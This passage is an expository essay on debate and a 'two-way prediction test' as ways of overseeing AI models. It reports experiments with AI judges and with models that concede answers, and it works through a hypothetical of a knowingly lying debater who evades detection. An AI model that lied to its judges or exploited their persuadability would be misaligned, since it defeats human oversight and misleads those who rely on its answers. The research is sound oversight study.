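The results for AI judges were mixed. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent after reading the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a change that was not quite statistically significant. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 per cent, which is about chance.

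Carro and colleagues also had panels of three AI judges discuss the debates with each other. When all three were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a judge who alone had the wrong answer. With three different models, the figures were 19 and 26 per cent, so the right answer had the advantage. An argument's success therefore depends partly on which models are judging it.

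### Letting a source give way

In Irving and colleagues' game, a debater who changes position loses. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed this penalty. It used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models naturally disagreed and one of them was right. In each round, the models identified the crux of their disagreement, and each then kept its own answer or adopted the other's. A weaker model read the discussion and chose the final answer.

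The judges were right on 62.1 per cent of questions with this method, compared with 49.2 per cent after an ordinary debate and 19.6 per cent without help. They were right on 57.0 per cent when shown two independent arguments with no discussion. But always trusting the better model of each pair would have given the right answer 64.6 per cent of the time.

The judge contributed very little. The two models reached agreement at least 96 per cent of the time, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method's success therefore depended on whether the right model gave way. Jiang and colleagues recorded how often each model kept or changed a right or wrong answer, and from their figures one can work out how often it gave up each kind:

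| Model | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

When Kimi K2 conceded, that was some evidence that it had been wrong. GPT-4o was easily swayed and gave up right answers as readily as wrong ones, so a judge could learn almost nothing from its concessions about which source was right. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are trying to find the truth. If Bob is willing to lie and Alice is willing to be persuaded, allowing concessions helps Bob.

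### Debate and the two-way test

To judge a debate, a person has to understand at least the last step, such as whether 51 is divisible by 3. In the two-way test, the judge only has to compare predictions with answers. A program can do this if the answers are short, just as it can check a quotation against a text or run code on a counterexample. However, a correct prediction shows only that one source understands the other, not that an answer is wrong, as a counterexample would.

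Persuasive skill matters much less in the two-way test. If Alice predicts that Bob will say 3 and he does, her prediction is correct however well either of them argues. This protects a knowledgeable source who argues badly, like Kenton and colleagues' critic, which could recognise mistakes but struggled to convince the judge. It also protects a judge who prefers long arguments. The protection weakens if the answers are essays, because a source could write a vague prediction that seems to fit almost any answer.

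Debate works better than the two-way test when a source knows the truth and lies about it. Suppose Alice and Bob both know there are 25 primes up to 100, but Alice has decided to say 26. She can predict that an honest Bob will say 25, but he can't predict her answer, since she could just as well have said 24 or 30. The two-way test therefore identifies her as the more knowledgeable source. In the debate, she eventually has to defend 51 as a prime. Asking the debaters to predict each other's next move wouldn't help the judge, because Alice knows where she will add the extra prime and can predict every challenge Bob will make, while he can't predict where she will add it.

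Debate works best when the two sources are about equally capable, because each has to be able to find the other's errors. The two-way test, however, needs one of them to know more. A judge who doesn't know which is the case could use both methods by having each source write down a prediction of the other's answer before the debate. If Bob had tossed a coin to make himself unpredictable, he would then have to defend whatever answer it gave him. The amateur historian could still predict that the scholar would say Shakespeare, but he would also have to answer her objections.

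Whether the predictions would improve on the debate alone is an open question. Khan, Carro, Elasky, Jiang, Kenton and their colleagues didn't ask debaters to predict each other's answers. The nearest equivalent is Elasky and colleagues' critic, which states whether it agrees with a solution before the speeches begin. But the critic has already read the solution by then, so it isn't predicting the answer.

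Debates with assigned sides can't settle the question, because each debater already knows what the other has to defend. Jiang and colleagues' 620 disagreements would be better, since the models chose their own answers. Researchers could collect the models' predictions of each other's mistakes on these questions, then show one group of judges the debate, another the predictions, and a third both.
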